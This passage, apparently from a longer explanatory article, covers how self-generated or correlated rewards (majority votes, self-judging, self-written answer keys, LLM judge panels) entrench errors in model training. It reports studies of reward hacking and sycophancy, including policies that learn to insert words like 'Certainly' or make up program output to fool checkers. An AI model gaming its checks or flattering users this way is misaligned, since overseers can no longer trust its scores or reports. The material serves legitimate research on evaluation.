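The assumption that d is constant may be too optimistic, because a policy can exploit a large bias more easily than a small one. If each round adds g · b(t) instead of d, the bias approaches w · h / (w − g) as long as g is smaller than w. With w = 0.1 and g = 0.05, that is twice the human bias. If g is larger than w, the bias grows faster and faster despite the human labels.

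### A model that grades itself by majority vote

Mathematics is a good place to observe this kind of feedback, because researchers can check the rewards against an answer key. In majority-vote training, the policy attempts each problem many times. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer, and 0 otherwise. The policy's own answers serve as the reference, so the method uses no reward model or LLM judge.

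He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why this can't correct a wrong majority. The ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. Suppose the policy gives one wrong answer in 40% of attempts, the right answer in 35%, and various others in the rest. With β = 1, three ideal updates raise the share of the wrong answer to 64%, 83% and 93%, while the right answer falls to 21%, 10% and 4%. Real updates move the policy in the same direction, but less far. He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up always giving the initial majority answer if that answer stays the majority answer and every update makes it more likely.

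When an evaluator's errors enter its own reference, training can still look successful at first. When He and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model, training on majority votes initially matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, the share of correct rewards in one such run fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 training steps. Even with the most stable settings He and colleagues found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

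Early success is possible because a wrong majority can still produce mostly correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the majority answer was right on only 37% of problems at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose that in ten attempts the policy gives the same wrong answer three times, the right answer once, and six different wrong answers. Those six correctly earn nothing, but the repeated wrong answer is rewarded and the right answer is not, so four rewards are incorrect. If training then makes the answers more alike, the same wrong label makes more rewards incorrect. Once the majority answer appears in nine attempts and the right answer in the tenth, all ten rewards are incorrect.

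To see whether training corrects individual mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward instead of a vote. On 22 of them, the model only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Average accuracy can hide such effects. Gupta and Joshi cite majority-vote experiments on three models that lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained the ability to solve 0.7%, although average accuracy stayed level or rose.

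### Where outside labels help most

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, compared training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. The majority answers became steadily less accurate before performance collapsed, and removing the wrong ones kept training stable. This suggests that the wrong labels cause the collapse, rather than self-training itself. But removing them all requires a full answer key, so developers who can label only a few problems must choose which ones.

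A label is more valuable if it changes the training signal more. The training algorithm turns the rewards for one problem into advantages by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose four of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right one, and two give other wrong answers. Rewarding the majority answer gives those four attempts an advantage of +1 and the rest −1. Rewarding the true answer gives the two right attempts +1.73 and the other six −0.58. The Euclidean distance between these two lists of advantages is 5.0. If none of the eight attempts were right, rewarding the true answer would give them all an advantage of zero, and the distance would be only 2.8. Labels are therefore especially valuable on problems where the policy usually repeats one mistake but sometimes finds the right answer.

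Developers can calculate this distance only after obtaining the label. Wang and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts it with small classifiers. CARE first keeps the problems whose majority answers are most likely to be right. Of the remaining problems, it obtains true answers for those with the largest predicted distance and discards the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen3.

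| Training labels | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20%, majority answers for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| CARE, with true answers for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, because the wrong majority answers on the other problems stayed in the training data. Part of CARE's advantage comes from discarding such problems. Random labelling also worked better when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled fifth.

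An automatic outside check can replace some of these labels. Gupta and Joshi report that when a proof checker had to confirm each majority answer, training worked about as well as with true answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 across nine benchmarks for one model. Even a poor check can help. In another study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a software tool accepted were right, but giving those answers extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the tool to exclude answers made results worse.

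### Training a model to agree with itself

Majority voting is one form of consistency training, which pushes a model to respond similarly across repeated samples, prompt wordings or answer formats. Most forms need no human labels. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 language models that they had deliberately trained to have one of four faults:

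- reward hacking, where the model exploits flaws in how a task is graded
- emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad advice, such as risky financial tips, leads to harmful answers on other subjects
- reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews
- sycophancy, where the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic question

Five of the methods have the model generate its own training answers. For example, one samples three answers and keeps the one with the highest average log probability under the model. Another has the model act as an LLM judge and attach a score to its answer. The other two methods train the model to respond to a misleading prompt as it would to a neutral one.

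| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Misleading cues | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The methods that compare prompts had the largest effects, both good and bad. One reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. In earlier work, models usually answered neutral prompts honestly, so copying those answers reinforced good behaviour. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on neutral prompts, so the reference answers contained the fault the training was meant to remove.

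They also used a separate reward model from the Skywork series to choose the training answers. Again, reward hacking and emergent misalignment decreased, but sycophancy increased. An outside evaluator is therefore not enough if it doesn't penalize the fault.

Africa and Mani derive a condition under which choosing the highest-scoring of k answers makes a fault more common. If the probability of the fault never falls as the score rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to have the fault as a random one, and this risk never falls as k grows. If the probability never rises with the score, selection has the opposite effect. Suppose half of all answers score high, and 40% of these are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is sycophantic 30% of the time, but the highest-scoring of three is sycophantic 37.5% of the time.

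In the experiments, η was nearly flat for most combinations of method and fault, so selection should have changed little. Yet the faults changed considerably, even with k = 1, where there was nothing to select. In one such test, reward hacking fell by 22 points when the model scored its own answers and by 17 with the confidence method. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably a distribution shift in the training answers. The generated answers as a whole differ from what the model would normally write, whichever of them a method selects.

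As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer per prompt, written by always taking the most likely next word, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and barely changed sycophancy (−0.7). The confidence method raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and having the model revise its own draft raised it by 7.8. They attribute these increases to scoring and selection, but that doesn't explain the increase from the revision method, which doesn't score or select answers.

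Sycophancy may persist because the sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. When models of 8 and 70 billion parameters generated training answers for the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The results may not carry over to deployed chatbots. Africa and Mani created the faults artificially and relied on LLM judges for many of the measurements. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of two Llama models but hardly changed in the versions already trained with instruction tuning and RLHF.

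### A judge that learns with its policy

Moral questions have no answer key, so it is tempting to have a model judge its own answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model dilemmas from classic novels and had it write eight arguments about each. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded the arguments that won. The policy and the judge shared weights, so every update changed both.

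| Test of the policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, on either side of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The rows after the first show little or no improvement, and the model did worse on the fables, the only test with definite right answers. A developer who looked only at the first row would still conclude that the model's moral judgment had improved.

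After training with order-swapping checks, the model gave steadier moral verdicts but became a less consistent judge of arguments. It reversed its preference between two human-written arguments when their order changed in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. On pairs where its verdict was stable both before and after training, its agreement with people barely changed (82.4% before, 82.2% after).

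De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't train a policy against a fixed judge, so their result may come from rewarding good arguments in general rather than from self-judging. They also ran each version of the experiment only once.

### An answer key that repeats the mistake

Running a program may not be an outside check on a model if the model also wrote the program. The computer executes the code correctly whatever the model predicts, but the code may contain the model's own mistake. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, tested this by fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to read "at most n" as "less than n".

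The model then wrote its own tasks. Each had a description, such as "count the prices that are at most 7", and a program whose output became the answer key. The model attempted each task eight times from the description alone. If between one and seven attempts matched the key, the model trained on those attempts.

For the prices 3, 5, 7, 7 and 9, the right answer is 4, but the misreading gives 2. The model's programs contained the same misreading, so they also returned 2. The key contained the same mistake in all 1,302 tasks the researchers checked. After three rounds, the model correctly answered at most 3% of such test questions.

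When the original model from before the fine-tuning wrote the programs for the key, the share of correct answers rose to between 23% and 58% in four runs. One of these runs reached 88% after six rounds. This is close to a best case, because Chauhan and colleagues knew that the original model rarely made this mistake. Developers who don't know what mistakes their model makes can't choose a second model as reliably.

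Even a correct key didn't always help. The researchers also trained the model to count from zero when asked for "the k-th smallest" number. It made this mistake in nearly every attempt, so its answers almost never matched a correct key and the filter removed those tasks. In one run, the error rate fell only from 100% to 96% after six rounds.

Correcting the first mistake also created a new one. Nearly all the training tasks had the limit itself in the list, so the model learned to count one more value than before without learning exactly when to. When asked how many of the prices above are at most 8, it might also count the 9. After three rounds, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of attempts on such questions, which it had usually answered correctly before. Tests that include only the old mistake can't reveal the new one, so an anchor set for a corrected evaluator also needs similar items that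 the evaluator scored correctly before the correction.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

A panel of different models seems a safer reference than one model's own judgments. But the nine LLM judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* were worth only about two independent votes, a figure that comes from Kish's formula for the effective number of votes,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · φ),

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. As n grows, the result approaches 1/φ, about 2.6. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could therefore never provide the equivalent of three independent votes.

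On the language test MNLI, the majority vote of the panel's nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, only 0.2 points more than the best single judge. If the judges had had the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. If developers refitted a reward model only on these unanimous labels, about one label in eleven would be wrong, and developers could not tell which from the votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94. The effective number was 1.99 on preference pairs from RewardBench.

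By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the study defined the right answer as the majority choice of 100 people, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

### When self-correction works

Self-correction can work if a model's most common answer is usually right, because training then makes the model give that answer more reliably. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which majority-vote training on a small set of test problems raised a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 12.9% to 40.2%. He et al. also found that small datasets can prevent collapse. In one experiment, they trained a model on each of six problems separately, where the answers it rewarded were mostly wrong. The model still went from wrong to right answers on two other problems, probably because its confidence was a better guide to correctness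 on those.

Another favourable case is a task where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Integrating a function can be difficult, but a computer can check a proposed integral by evaluating it at a few points. Proof checkers and program tests work similarly. The check doesn't become less accurate as the policy improves, provided the test or formal statement captures what people want.

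In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, the model often rounded 54.5 to 55, although Python, the language used in the tasks, rounds it to 54. Training on the output of executed programs reduced this mistake from about 61% of attempts to 4%. The model's mistake couldn't enter the answer key because Python's rules determined what was correct. But those rules can't be used to check what "at most" means in a written request.

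### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Some errors in a reference do surprisingly little harm. Consider an automatic checker that gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. It accepts a right answer with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer with probability FP, the false-positive rate. The average advantage of being right is the difference,

J = 1 − FP − FN.

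If both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6. Right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, so random errors at these rates weaken the training signal without reversing it. At J = 0 the signal disappears, and below zero wrong answers receive more reward on average.

Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with no rewards reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the formula doesn't predict how much noise every model can tolerate.

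Systematic errors can be much worse if the policy learns to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add decimal numbers and introduced faults into a perfect checker. One version accepted any response containing "Certainly", and the policy learned to put this word in front of mostly correct working. Once nearly every response earned the full reward, little signal remained to improve the arithmetic. Another version accepted any response containing "python", and the policy began to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% for the perfect checker.

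The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the policy later produced the trigger far more often. Measuring a checker on a fixed set of old responses can miss this increase. Rejecting correct answers was less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers with certain formatting, the policy learned to avoid that formatting and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker.

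LLM judges have similar weaknesses. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge tended to accept responses that opened with generic phrases about reasoning, and after training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". The corresponding failure with a reward model is overoptimization.

How much outside checking a policy needs also depends on the error. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the perfect checker on every tenth training step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.
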